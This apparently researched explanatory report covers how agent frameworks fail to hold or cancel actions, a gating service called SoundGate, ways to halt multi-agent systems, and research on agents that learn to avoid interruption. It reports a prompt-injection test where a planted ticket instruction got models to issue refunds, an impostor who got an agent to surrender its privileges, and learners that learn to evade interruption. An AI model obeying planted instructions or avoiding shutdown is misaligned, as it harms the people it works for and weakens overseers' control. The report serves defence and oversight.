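Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how the tool runs, which the owner would never see. Python can interrupt a tool that regularly hands back control, but not one that is busy in a separate worker thread. The framework may therefore mark a run as cancelled while a tool in a worker thread is still sending a payment. In LangGraph.js, even a tool that regularly handed back control kept running after cancellation.

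A false time-out report is especially dangerous for the bookkeeping service, because the orchestrator may order the payment again while the first one is still on its way to the bank. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan tested them with an external one. CrewAI reports a time-out only after the late action has taken effect. OpenAI's framework doesn't let developers set its built-in time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but avoids a false report.

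Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to check that his hand-written tests hadn't used an unusual layout. Each workflow had three to eight tasks and one approval pause.

| Position of the action | Actions that took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same step as the pause | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the pause on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

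The pause therefore works for actions that come after it. A LangGraph developer could prevent the leak in the cake example by placing the decorator's fee after the owner's approval. This is harder when the model decides during the run which actions to request together. The random tests covered only LangGraph, so other frameworks may differ in exactly which actions a pause stops.

### How often models trigger the leak

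A leak can occur only when a step contains both a pause and another action. Khan gave language models ten tasks in which they could use one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools. Among runs that used the consequential tool, GPT-4o requested it together with a lookup in 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. He then used LangGraph to run three tasks likely to produce such combined requests, 100 times each per model.

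| Model | Runs with a leak | Runs with a leak when SoundGate was added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |

Without SoundGate, Khan's repair, every combined request led to a leak. This is little evidence about the models, because his test workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the pause had come directly before the action, LangGraph would have held the action, as it did in all 363 such cases among the random workflows. The 215 leaks show that the failure can happen with real models, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in ordinary service.

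The everyday risk looks much lower on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with online shops and airlines. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools. The models requested at least one consequential action in 71 of these turns and never combined one with a lookup. They usually looked up several things at once and then acted one step at a time. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 turns in which it requested any, while Claude never did.

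Some jobs make parallel requests far more likely. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs with two independent actions each, such as publishing software and notifying the team, it requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. He chose these jobs to produce this behaviour, but in tau-bench, the reference solutions to 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks require at least two consequential actions.

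An attacker can also increase the risk. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer-support ticket. GPT-4o requested the refund together with harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. Whenever a model did this, the refund went out during the approval pause. A low leak rate in ordinary work is therefore weak evidence that a system relying on such a pause would be safe under attack.

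### Reports from users and maintainers

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 relevant failures reported by other people. Six involved repeated work, two involved cancellation, and five involved handling several approvals at once. None of those five users reported an action that took effect while someone was deciding, so the outside evidence is weaker for the sibling leak than for the other failures. Some leaks may go unreported, however, because an operator may not notice that a payment went out before she rejected the plan.

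Maintainers have acknowledged part of the problem. According to Khan, one of them opened an issue about the missing barrier for simultaneous approvals, and developers merged a partial fix. They closed three related bugs in January 2026, but the request for a general barrier was still open when Khan wrote.

Khan also reported a fault in how LangGraph saves its progress. If the program crashes at a certain moment, it may repeat a completed action after restarting on one computer but not on another. He says several other developers reproduced the repeated action on different systems, and that three proposed changes would fix the fault. These reproductions support his findings about repeated actions but don't replicate the sibling leak.

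### SoundGate's rules

SoundGate runs as a separate program outside the framework. Before a tool performs a consequential action, a small piece of code around the tool submits the action to SoundGate and waits for an answer. The submission identifies the run, gives the action a key that should stay the same if the agent retries it, and states whether it needs a person's approval. SoundGate then applies its rules in a fixed order:

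1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action. This is the fence.
2. If it has already released an action with that key in that run, it refuses the new one as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

In the cake example, the firm marks both the refund and the decorator's fee as needing approval, so SoundGate holds both. When the owner rejects the refund, the fee remains on hold because it needs its own decision. She can reject the fee too, or cancel the run, which discards everything on hold and blocks later submissions. While the actions are on hold, the agents can continue looking things up, because a hold doesn't freeze the run.

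If the firm marks only the refund, SoundGate releases the fee immediately under rule 5. It closes the leak only if the firm marks every action that should wait. The owner then has more questions to answer, and SoundGate does not help her answer them well.

SoundGate also relies on the key to recognise a repeated action. "Refund for order 17" works because the agent will use it again if it repeats the refund. If the software creates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate can't recognise the repetition. If two different payments in a run share a key, SoundGate refuses the second, which is inconvenient but visible.

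SoundGate recognises duplicates only within one run. If a payment times out and the orchestrator starts a new run to retry it, SoundGate treats the same key as a new action and could release a second payment. The bookkeeping firm would have to reuse the original run identifier for retries, or rely on the bank to reject duplicates.

### Verification and overhead

SoundGate's decision-making core is small enough for Khan to check with formal methods. He wrote a mathematical model of it and used the program Verus to prove that the model obeys the rules when requests arrive one at a time. He used another program, TLC, to explore every possible order of events for up to four runs with three keys each, and found no violation in about 75 million distinct states. A third tool let him extend the proof to any number of runs and keys.

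These proofs cover only the model, so Khan also tested whether the program behaves the same way. He ran both on the same sequences of operations, 12 million in total, and their behavior never differed. Another tool checked the program with two simultaneous, competing requests. This testing is strong, but it doesn't prove that the program always matches the model.

The checking found real mistakes. In an early version, a tool could submit an action that needed approval and then resubmit it marked as not needing approval. SoundGate released the resubmitted action but kept the original on hold, so a later approval could release the action a second time. Khan fixed this fault and another involving late rejections. Elsewhere, the preprint attributes two different faults to the same verification work, so the full list is unclear.

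To measure the overhead, Khan ran 20 tau-bench shop conversations with SoundGate and 20 without it. SoundGate released all 20 consequential actions that the agents submitted and added about 1.1 milliseconds to each (3.3 at most). Conversations lasted about 37 seconds with or without it, so the delay was negligible. The program gave every approval automatically, so these times don't include a person's decision, which would take far longer.

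The agents did worse with SoundGate in 5 of the 20 pairs of conversations and better in 3. Khan attributes these differences to random variation in the models, which is plausible because SoundGate refused nothing, but 20 pairs are too few to rule out a small effect on task success.

A real payment service would need the more durable version of SoundGate, which saves each release, rejection or cancellation to disk before replying. Saving took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds under the loads Khan tested. After a forced crash, this version still recognised earlier releases and cancelled runs. It loses actions that were waiting for approval, but that is safe because the agent has to submit them again. If SoundGate is unavailable, the tools do not act, so an outage delays the bakery's payments instead of letting them through unchecked.

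### What the Temporal comparison shows

Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, a platform to which a firm might move its agents to solve these problems. Temporal records each completed piece of work so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan turned off automatic retries so that they couldn't cause a repeated action.

| Test | Result on Temporal |
|---|---|
| Approval pause | A parallel action took effect before the decision, so a rejection came too late |
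| Resume | The earlier action took effect only once |
| Cancellation | A tool that sent regular signals to Temporal stopped; one that didn't still completed its action |
| Time-out | The action took effect after the caller learned of the time-out |

Temporal passed the resume test because it returns the recorded result of completed work instead of repeating the work. A running tool receives notice of cancellation through its regular signals, called heartbeats. Temporal's documentation says that cancellation requires the tool's cooperation, and it doesn't suggest that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others. Khan therefore doesn't count these results as broken promises.

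For the bakery, Temporal would prevent a second deposit payment after a pause, but the decorator could still receive 200 euros before the owner had decided. When Khan added SoundGate, the gate held the parallel action and blocked it after the rejection. A firm that moves to Temporal for its reliable recovery would still need a gate for approvals.

### Actions that SoundGate cannot stop

In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every type of failure he had found in each of the six frameworks, provided that the tools submitted their actions to it. The guarantee depends on this condition, called complete mediation. Developers have to add a wrapper, which takes only 22 lines of Python, to every tool that can change something outside the system. If they forget the tool that pays freelancers, it can send the decorator's money without SoundGate checking the payment.

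As a second safeguard, the operating system can let a tool's process connect only to SoundGate. Khan demonstrated two ways to do this, so that a tool someone forgot to route through SoundGate causes an error instead of an unnoticed payment. The restriction would also block connections to the bank, so the firm would need a trusted program on the permitted route to forward approved transfers. Files and communication between programs on the same computer need separate restrictions. Khan built all these restrictions for Linux and did not test equivalents on other systems.

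Even with complete mediation, SoundGate can't recall an action it has released. In some card payments, a shop first reserves the customer's money and later collects it. Each step needs its own approval, and rejecting the collection leaves the reservation in place.

The fourth condition therefore holds only for actions that SoundGate has not yet released when someone cancels the run. Suppose the firm cancels a run of forty transfers. Ten are waiting for approval, twenty-five haven't reached SoundGate, and five have been released but haven't reached the bank. SoundGate discards the ten and refuses the twenty-five, but the other five can still go out.

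## Halting every part of a multi-agent system

SoundGate can't recall the five released transfers. It also acts at only one point, so the models keep planning and the agents keep running, and programs the agents have started may be working on other companies' computers.

### Six places to stop an agent

*The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Perez, lists six sites at which someone can halt a running agentic system, along with who controls each one and what a halt there achieves.

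| Site | Usual controller | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | New output | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Tool interfaces | The firm using the agents | Calls to the blocked tool | Retries, other tools and other routes |
| Agent server | That firm or its cloud company | The harness on that server | A copy of the harness started elsewhere |
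| Model server | Model provider | Answers to new requests | The harness, and tool calls it has already sent |
| Hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Work on the processors withheld | Chips already in use, because export controls govern only who acquires them |
| Power | Utility or data centre | The equipment it supplies | Equipment elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt logs |

Suppose the model provider cuts off all output just after the payments agent's model has requested a transfer of 840 euros. The harness already has the request, so it still sends the transfer to the bank. The harness may also retry failed transfers from a list, which doesn't require a model.

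If a firm blocks the payment tool, an agent might still enter a transfer in the accounting program, which sends its own batch to the bank overnight. Shutting down the agent server stops that agent, but not a second copy that the cloud company's software starts automatically when the first stops.

The tool interfaces and the agent server are still the best places for the bookkeeping firm to begin, since it controls both. As Perez points out, the harness is ordinary software, so revoking a credential or cutting a connection works regardless of what the model outputs. The firm rents its model, so it depends on the provider to halt the model itself.

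A halt at any of the six sites does not undo messages already sent, orders already placed or records already changed. Perez also says that the list is incomplete and that its numbering is not the order in which to shut the sites down. The July 2026 incident revealed another site, the shared software repository through which OpenAI's agents communicated. If a firm stops its agents but leaves such a channel intact, old requests may still be there when it restarts the agents.

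### How many actions a late order lets through

Suppose the firm has grown and runs 200 agents. If *N* agents each begin an action every *T* seconds, and a stop order takes *D* seconds to arrive, the number of actions that begin in the meantime is

$$n = \frac{N \times D}{T}$$

If 200 agents each act every 5 seconds and a halt takes effect 30 seconds after someone orders it, the agents take 200 × 30 / 5 = 1,200 actions in the meantime. Each further second of delay adds 40. Most of these actions may be harmless lookups, but if one in a hundred is a payment, twelve payments go out before the agents stop.

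The delay also includes the time people take to notice the problem and decide how to respond. If that takes five minutes, another 12,000 actions begin before anyone gives the order. A monitor can shorten this time. Perez cites a study of one monitor, SafetyDrift, which detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At one step every five seconds, that is 18.5 seconds of warning, so an order that takes 30 seconds to arrive would be more than 11 seconds too late on average. The warning would be early enough if it made the gate hold that agent's next action without waiting for a person.

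A stop order passed from agent to agent may never reach the newest ones. If each agent starts a child agent after two seconds, but the order takes three seconds to pass from an agent to its child, then after 30 seconds there are fifteen generations of agents and the order has reached only the tenth. The operator therefore has to switch off the function that starts new agents before telling the existing ones to stop.

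The stop order also needs authentication. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If the bookkeeping service obeyed anyone who typed "stop everything", an impostor could halt it or use the confusion to obtain its credentials. Authentication should run outside the agents, so that no agent decides whether the order applies to it.

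### Permissions that expire

A stop order may get lost, and a disconnected agent can't receive one. A lease avoids this problem because it is a permission that lapses after a fixed time unless a lease server renews it. Gray and Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across a network, but they also work for an agent's right to act. To halt the agents, the firm stops renewing their leases.

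The longest time until the last action ends is

$$T_{\max} = L + A + \varepsilon$$

Here *L* is the length of the lease, *A* is the duration of the longest action, and ε is the largest error between the clocks. Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds, the longest action takes 20, and the clocks differ by at most one second. In the worst case, an agent renews its lease just before the firm stops renewals. The gate's clock is one second slow, and the agent begins a 20-second action just before the gate treats the lease as expired. That action ends 60 + 20 + 1 = 81 seconds after renewals stop.

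The 81 seconds start when the lease server refuses renewals. If the order takes 30 seconds to reach that server, the total is 111 seconds. The gate must check the lease before every action, and agents must not be able to renew their own leases or reset the clock. *A*, the duration of the longest action, must also include any work that continues in the background. If an agent can start a script that sends payment reminders for an hour, *A* is 3,600 seconds unless the script needs a valid lease for each message.

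An expiring lease stops an agent more slowly than a stop order that arrives promptly, so a firm would use both. Shorter leases would reduce the longest time an agent could take to stop, but they make the service more vulnerable to connection failures. Suppose each agent renews its lease halfway through the term, renewals are spread evenly over time, and the connection to the lease server fails for 45 seconds.

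| Lease | Worst-case stopping time | Renewals per minute for 200 agents | Agents that lose permission during the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 31 seconds | 2,400 | 200 |
| 60 seconds | 81 seconds | 400 | About 100 |
| 10 minutes | 621 seconds | 40 | 0 |

With 60-second leases, each agent has between 30 and 60 seconds left when the connection fails. About half have less than 45 seconds, so their leases run out before the connection returns. With 10-second leases, a fault lasting less than a minute halts the whole service. An agent might have to stop halfway through the wages transfer. The firm could use short leases for payments and longer ones for reading mail. It could also treat a linked pair of transfers as one action, which makes *A* larger but avoids stopping between the two transfers.

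Some cloud services offer credentials that expire. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Perez describes proposals to build a similar limit into processors, which would need periodic authorisation to keep working. He adds that how well this works depends on who decides whether to renew, and on what evidence. If a program renews every lease until somebody objects, leases protect against a stop order getting lost, but not against a problem that nobody has noticed.

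### Halting the payments service

Suppose the firm learns at 10 a.m. that its agents are paying several customers' bills into the forger's account. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Block new work.** The firm closes the queue of incoming requests and switches off the function that starts agents. It also disables scheduled jobs and automatic retries, either of which could start work again without a new request.
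2. **Revoke credentials.** It cancels the agents' bank logins and stops renewing their leases. Some services check only the expiry time written into a credential, so cancelling it elsewhere has no effect until then. The staff need a separate login of their own, because they still have to look up transfers and recall them.
3. **Stop child agents.** The harness should keep a list of every agent and background program it has started. The orchestrator's own account isn't enough, since its context may have lost some of them. The firm takes the list after blocking new agents; otherwise the list would be out of date as soon as it was complete.
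4. **Account for actions in flight.** The staff look up each of the five released transfers at the bank. Suppose three have gone through, one is still pending and one has produced no reply. They recall the pending one, and they search for the last by its reference number before anyone sends it again.
5. **Preserve evidence.** They save the logs, memory stores, contexts and queues to a system that no agent can change. Where possible, they suspend the agents' processes first and end them later, because ending a process discards whatever it held only in working memory. Cutting the power would be worse, since it could also damage the logs.
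6. **Confirm silence.** They check that no agent, queue or background program can still cause a payment.

The first two steps matter most for speed, and one program can do both together. Accounting for the transfers may take hours because it depends on the bank.

Perez proposes that the law require a delay before some actions become irreversible, for example by holding a transfer before it settles. If the bank held transfers to unfamiliar accounts for ten minutes, and SoundGate had released all five within the past few minutes, the firm could still recall them all. He would limit such delays to actions whose possible harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

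### Why a quiet dashboard proves little

The firm's dashboard may show every agent as idle while work continues. Suppose the dashboard checks the research agent at 10:05:00 and finds it idle. One second later, the payments agent sends the research agent a question and becomes idle. The dashboard then checks the payments agent and finds it idle. Each reading was correct when taken, but the research agent is now working on the question.

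Computer scientists call the problem of confirming that every part of a distributed system has halted termination detection. A distributed computation has ended only when every participant is idle and no message is in transit, and no observer can check all the participants at the same instant. Counting messages helps, but a single count can mislead because the monitor checks the agents one after another.

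| Time | Event | Messages sent, as counted so far | Messages received, as counted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05:00 | The monitor finds the research agent idle | 0 | 0 |
| 10:05:01 | The orchestrator sends the research agent a task and becomes idle | 0 | 0 |
| 10:05:02 | The research agent messages the payments agent and continues working | 0 | 0 |
| 10:05:03 | The payments agent reads the message and becomes idle | 0 | 0 |
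| 10:05:04 | The monitor finds the orchestrator idle, with one message sent | 1 | 0 |
| 10:05:05 | The monitor finds the payments agent idle, with one message received | 1 | 1 |

The totals match and every agent was idle when the monitor checked it, yet the research agent is still busy. Mattern's 1987 method adds a second round of counting after the first has finished. In the second round, the monitor would count two messages sent and two received, because the count now includes the research agent's own messages. These totals differ from those of the first round, so the monitor can't declare the work finished.

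The work has ended if, in both rounds, every agent is idle and the total number of messages sent equals the total received, and these totals are the same in the second round as in the first. Counts never go down, so unchanged totals mean that no agent sent or received anything between its two readings. Between the rounds, therefore, no messages were in transit, and every agent was still idle because it had received nothing since its first reading that could wake it.

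This argument assumes that only a counted message can wake an agent. But a timer can also wake an AI agent to start the monthly payroll, as can a customer's e-mail. Some messages between agents also go uncounted, because the mill's agent doesn't report its counts to the bookkeeping firm and the monitor doesn't include messages on an unauthorised board like the one in July. The harness should do the counting, because an agent's own report may be wrong.

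Dijkstra and Scholten published a method in 1980 that suits an orchestrator with many child agents. Each agent reports that it has finished only when it is idle and every agent to which it gave work has reported back. The orchestrator then needs reports only from its own children. However, if one of those children crashes before reporting, the orchestrator waits indefinitely. Leases help here because the gate refuses an agent's actions after 81 seconds, whether or not the agent has answered.

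Saving evidence from a running system is difficult for the same reason. Suppose the firm copies the orchestrator's records just before it orders a payment, and copies the payments agent's records just after the order arrives. The saved files then show that the order was received but not that it was sent. If the timing is reversed, they show an order that was sent but never received. After a restart from either set of files, the agents may lose or repeat the payment.

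Chandy and Lamport solved this in 1985 with an algorithm for consistent snapshots. Applied to the agents, it works like this:

1. One agent's harness saves the agent's state, then sends a marker to each agent that it can message before it sends anything else.
2. When another agent's harness receives its first marker, it saves that agent's state and sends out markers in the same way.
3. For each of its other incoming connections, the harness also saves the messages that arrive between its own save and the marker on that connection.

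The third step captures messages in transit. The algorithm assumes that connections deliver every message, in order. The snapshot is a state the system could have passed through, though it may not match any single moment, and it includes no effect without its cause. If it shows every agent idle and no messages in transit, the work has ended, because that condition persists unless something outside the system starts new work.

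For the bookkeeping firm, suspending every agent and then copying everything, including the queues, is simpler. The bank won't take part in either procedure, so the firm still has to compare its files with the bank's list of transfers. The firm can most directly confirm that the system is silent by checking that all leases have expired, that the gate has refused every later attempt, and that the bank has no transfer the firm can't explain.

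### The National Cyber Security Centre's interim advice

On 20 August 2026, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on AI agents. The accountants' institute ICAEW notes that the advice is for designers and operators in organisations of all sizes. In July, a government-backed assessment had identified 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The most serious was a failed attack on an open-source software project, and the researchers found no resulting harm.

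The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this includes restricting the agents' network access and, when necessary, their communications with model infrastructure. In Perez's list, those measures act at the tool interfaces and cut the link to the model server. They suit a firm that rents its model, because it can block its agents' requests without asking the provider to act.

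Several of the NCSC's other recommendations make such a halt easier. It advises giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials limited to its task, and treating sessions that are already logged in as something an agent could misuse. It also recommends closing connections by default and, where possible, running the agents, the supporting infrastructure and the model service separately. A named person should be responsible for the agents' operations, with real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene. The NCSC warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

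Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that organisations should also make it easy for others to identify where an agent's activity comes from. In July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing whose agents were responsible. If it had known, it could have asked OpenAI to stop them at the source.

The advice is sensible, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. A firm that follows the advice still has to decide what "immediately" means. With the leases described above, a halt could take up to 81 seconds after renewals stop. The firm has to test its own system to find out whether it meets that limit.

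### Stand-down drills

The Homeland Security Newswire opinion piece *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls such a test a stand-down drill. The organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that the agent has lost access to systems and stopped all activity. The article argues that organisations must run these drills on whole teams of agents, and should not give agents access to systems until they are sure the agents will obey.

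A halt shouldn't rely on agents obeying it, as the article acknowledges, so a drill should include agents that don't cooperate. The bookkeeping firm could connect all 200 agents to a simulated bank and replace a few of them with simple programs that ignore every order and keep requesting payments. If one of those payments reaches the simulated bank after the leases should have expired, the gate is faulty, however well the real agents behaved.

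The drill should happen during a busy period, at a time the people on duty don't expect. Some agents should have child agents, and some should be in the middle of their longest action. One should have lost its network connection, and another should have a scheduled job due a few minutes later. In some drills the orchestrator should already have crashed, because a crash may be the reason a real halt is necessary.

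The firm would record when the last side effect reached the simulated bank and how many actions began after the order. It would also check whether staff could account for every transfer and whether the saved records were complete. The test has to continue until the scheduled job comes due, even if the dashboard shows no activity before then.

A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. A system with a true failure rate of nearly 14% would still pass 20 drills in a row one time in twenty. Drills are more useful for finding particular faults, such as a tool that someone forgot to connect to the gate, and the firm should repeat them whenever it changes a model, a tool or the harness.

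### Commercial kill switches

Security companies have begun to sell halting tools. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, CrowdStrike claims its AI Kill Switch can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network. These functions cover the agent server and part of the tool interfaces. They would not recall a transfer or stop an agent on another company's computers. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia launched Sentry, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection meant to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their boundaries.

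Neither article cites an independent test, so these remain the vendors' claims. A useful published test would stop a team of agents with background programs and delayed jobs, then measure the time until the last side effect. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is identifying in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. He has a commercial interest too, but the objection is fair. At 40 actions per second, 24,000 actions would begin during a ten-minute search for the right agent.

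### Stopping some agents or all of them

If the forged invoice has affected only the bakery, the firm would like to halt the bakery's agents and keep serving everyone else. It can do this only if it has already given the bakery's agents separate identities and credentials. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends in IT Brew that companies list all their agents and divide them into small groups whose access they can revoke separately.

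In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

A selective halt can also stop too little. If the research agent has written the false account number to a shared supplier list, other customers' agents may continue paying the forger. The firm often has to decide before it knows how far the number has spread. It could stop all payments at once but let agents continue to read mail and prepare bills, then allow payments again for each customer as it checks them. This is less disruptive than shutting down all the servers. It would be the wrong choice if the agents were leaking confidential data, since reading and sending messages would then be the dangerous actions.

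Stopping everything can itself cause harm. Perez draws comparisons with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, and a railway, where stopping one train affects the rest of the network. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to be able to halt in a "safe state" but, as Perez notes, doesn't define the term.

For the bookkeeping service, a safe state could mean that no agent has a working credential, the staff have accounted for every transfer, and someone is responsible for each unfinished job. If wages are due that afternoon, a person must also be able to pay them. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption, and that institutions should keep offline copies of essential records and test restoring them. On a smaller scale, the bakery needs an up-to-date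 payroll list that no agent can alter and a bank login that still works for its owner.

### Restarting

Restarting the agents may repeat the failure within seconds. The queue may still contain the thirty-five transfers that SoundGate stopped, and if the orchestrator starts a new run to complete them, SoundGate won't link it to the cancelled run. The firm should review or empty the queues before any agent can read them. It also has to remove the false number and everything derived from it, settle the status of the five released transfers, and issue new credentials, because an agent may have copied the old ones into a file or message.

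The firm should also understand what went wrong before it restarts, which OpenAI had not done when it resumed its tests in early July.

A staged restart limits the damage if the firm has missed something. The firm could first let ten agents read mail and prepare payments without sending them. Those ten could then make small payments, with a person approving each one, before all 200 agents return to normal work. If a stop order takes 30 seconds to work, ten agents can complete 60 actions in that time, compared with 1,200 for the full group. Before each stage, the firm should decide what result would make it halt again, and it should keep the leases short until the last stage is over.

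Anthropic restored its two models in stages as well. According to Perez, it trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass of its safeguards, the government validated the repair, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. That repair addressed one known fault, but the bookkeeping firm would also have to check for other forged invoices, since the false account number may have come from more than one and the research agent will read the same inboxes again as soon as it restarts.

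## Whether agents learn to avoid interruption

A halt can change how agents behave after the restart. An agent that is still learning from its results may come to favor actions that lead to fewer halts. A software-enforced stop would still end the run, but people might rarely get a good chance to use it.

Researchers have studied this mainly in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to collect more reward.

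### A robot that stays out of the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it indoors, so it receives no reward for that trip. The average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. The rewards were correct, since the owner does want the boxes brought in, but the interruptions have changed the task the robot is learning.

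Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, instead of as an event in the world like the rain. If π is the agent's own policy and π<sup>INT</sup> is the forced behaviour, such as standing still, the agent follows

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi) = \theta_t I\,\pi^{\text{INT}} + (1 - \theta_t I)\,\pi$$

*I* is 1 when someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θ<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the agent then responds. This probability must start below 1, because constant interruptions could prevent the agent from ever trying some actions, and rise towards 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions and any forced behaviour, some such sequence of θ<sub>t</sub> lets it learn to act as well as if it would never be interrupted again. The definition covers only what the agent learns and assumes that the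 button works.

### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table *Q* that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state. After an action brings reward *r* and leads to a new state *s*′, each method moves its estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

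Here γ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new state, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes there.

Suppose the robot is at the warehouse door. Going out gives no reward in itself. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box gives a reward of 1 and standing still gives 0. For such a short job, γ can be 1.

| What the robot does once outside | Q-learning's target for going out | Sarsa's target for going out |
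|---|---|---|
| Carries a box (half the time) | 1 | 1 |
| Stands still because of an interruption (half the time) | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 |

With Q-learning, the robot values going out at 1 and goes. With Sarsa, it values going out at 0.5, less than the 0.6 it can earn indoors, because Sarsa's estimate includes the forced action as if the robot had chosen it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change they call Safe Sarsa. It updates the table using an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one.

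Their proof for Q-learning requires finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of action values, can easily have the same property.

They also do not resolve how agents should handle scheduled interruptions. If the bookkeeping firm halts its agents at 2 a.m. every night, it wants the payments agent to finish the wages transfer before then or put it off. An agent that acts as if no interruption will come might start the transfer at 1:59.

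### Two cars on a narrow road

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at once. They write that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge", which is hard to accept after Khan's tests of cancellation. But they are right that a working switch doesn't determine what agents learn from its use.

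In the paper's example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars receive a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for following too closely. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, since the penalty reduces its reward less than Adam's braking does. When Adam needs to brake on a snowy road, he can't do so safely. Bob's car learned this behavior from interruptions to Adam's car, even though Bob never interrupted his own. A malicious passenger could use the same effect to teach a dangerous habit to the car behind.

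Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for one agent would not solve the problem. The best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and most algorithms for several learners have no guarantee of reaching the best policy anyway. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore set conditions on each step of learning instead of on the final result:

1. **Exploration continues.** For some sequence of θ<sub>t</sub> that rises to 1, the agents go on trying every combination of actions in every state, without end.
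2. **Updates don't depend on interruptions.** Given the agents' current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new table is the same whatever the value of θ.

For agent *i* in a group of *m*, the second condition is

$$P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t, \theta\big) = P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t\big)$$

Interruptions may still affect which of several stable outcomes the agents reach, because they can lead the agents to update some entries more often than others.

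The second condition leads to the definition of a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if its update formula doesn't use θ and interruptions can affect what an agent records only by changing which actions the group takes. Q-learning is neutral, but Sarsa isn't, because it also records the next action, which an interruption may have forced.

The first condition becomes harder to meet as the group grows. In the worst case, an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and a new combination of actions comes up only when every agent explores and ignores the interruption at the same step. If each agent explores with probability 0.1 and ignores an interruption with probability 0.1, this happens once in 100 steps for one agent, once in 10,000 for two and once in a million for three.

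El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that exploration can nevertheless continue forever if both probabilities fall slowly enough. One schedule that works is

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{c}{\log t}, \qquad \theta_t = 1 - \frac{c'}{\log t}$$

where ε<sub>t</sub> is the probability of exploring, and *c* and *c*′ are constants between 0 and 1. With *c*′ = 1, an agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. They point out that faster schedules may be good enough in practice, because real operators don't interrupt everyone all the time. Even so, no firm should let an agent with access to a bank ignore stop orders so that it can explore, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator.

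### What each agent can observe

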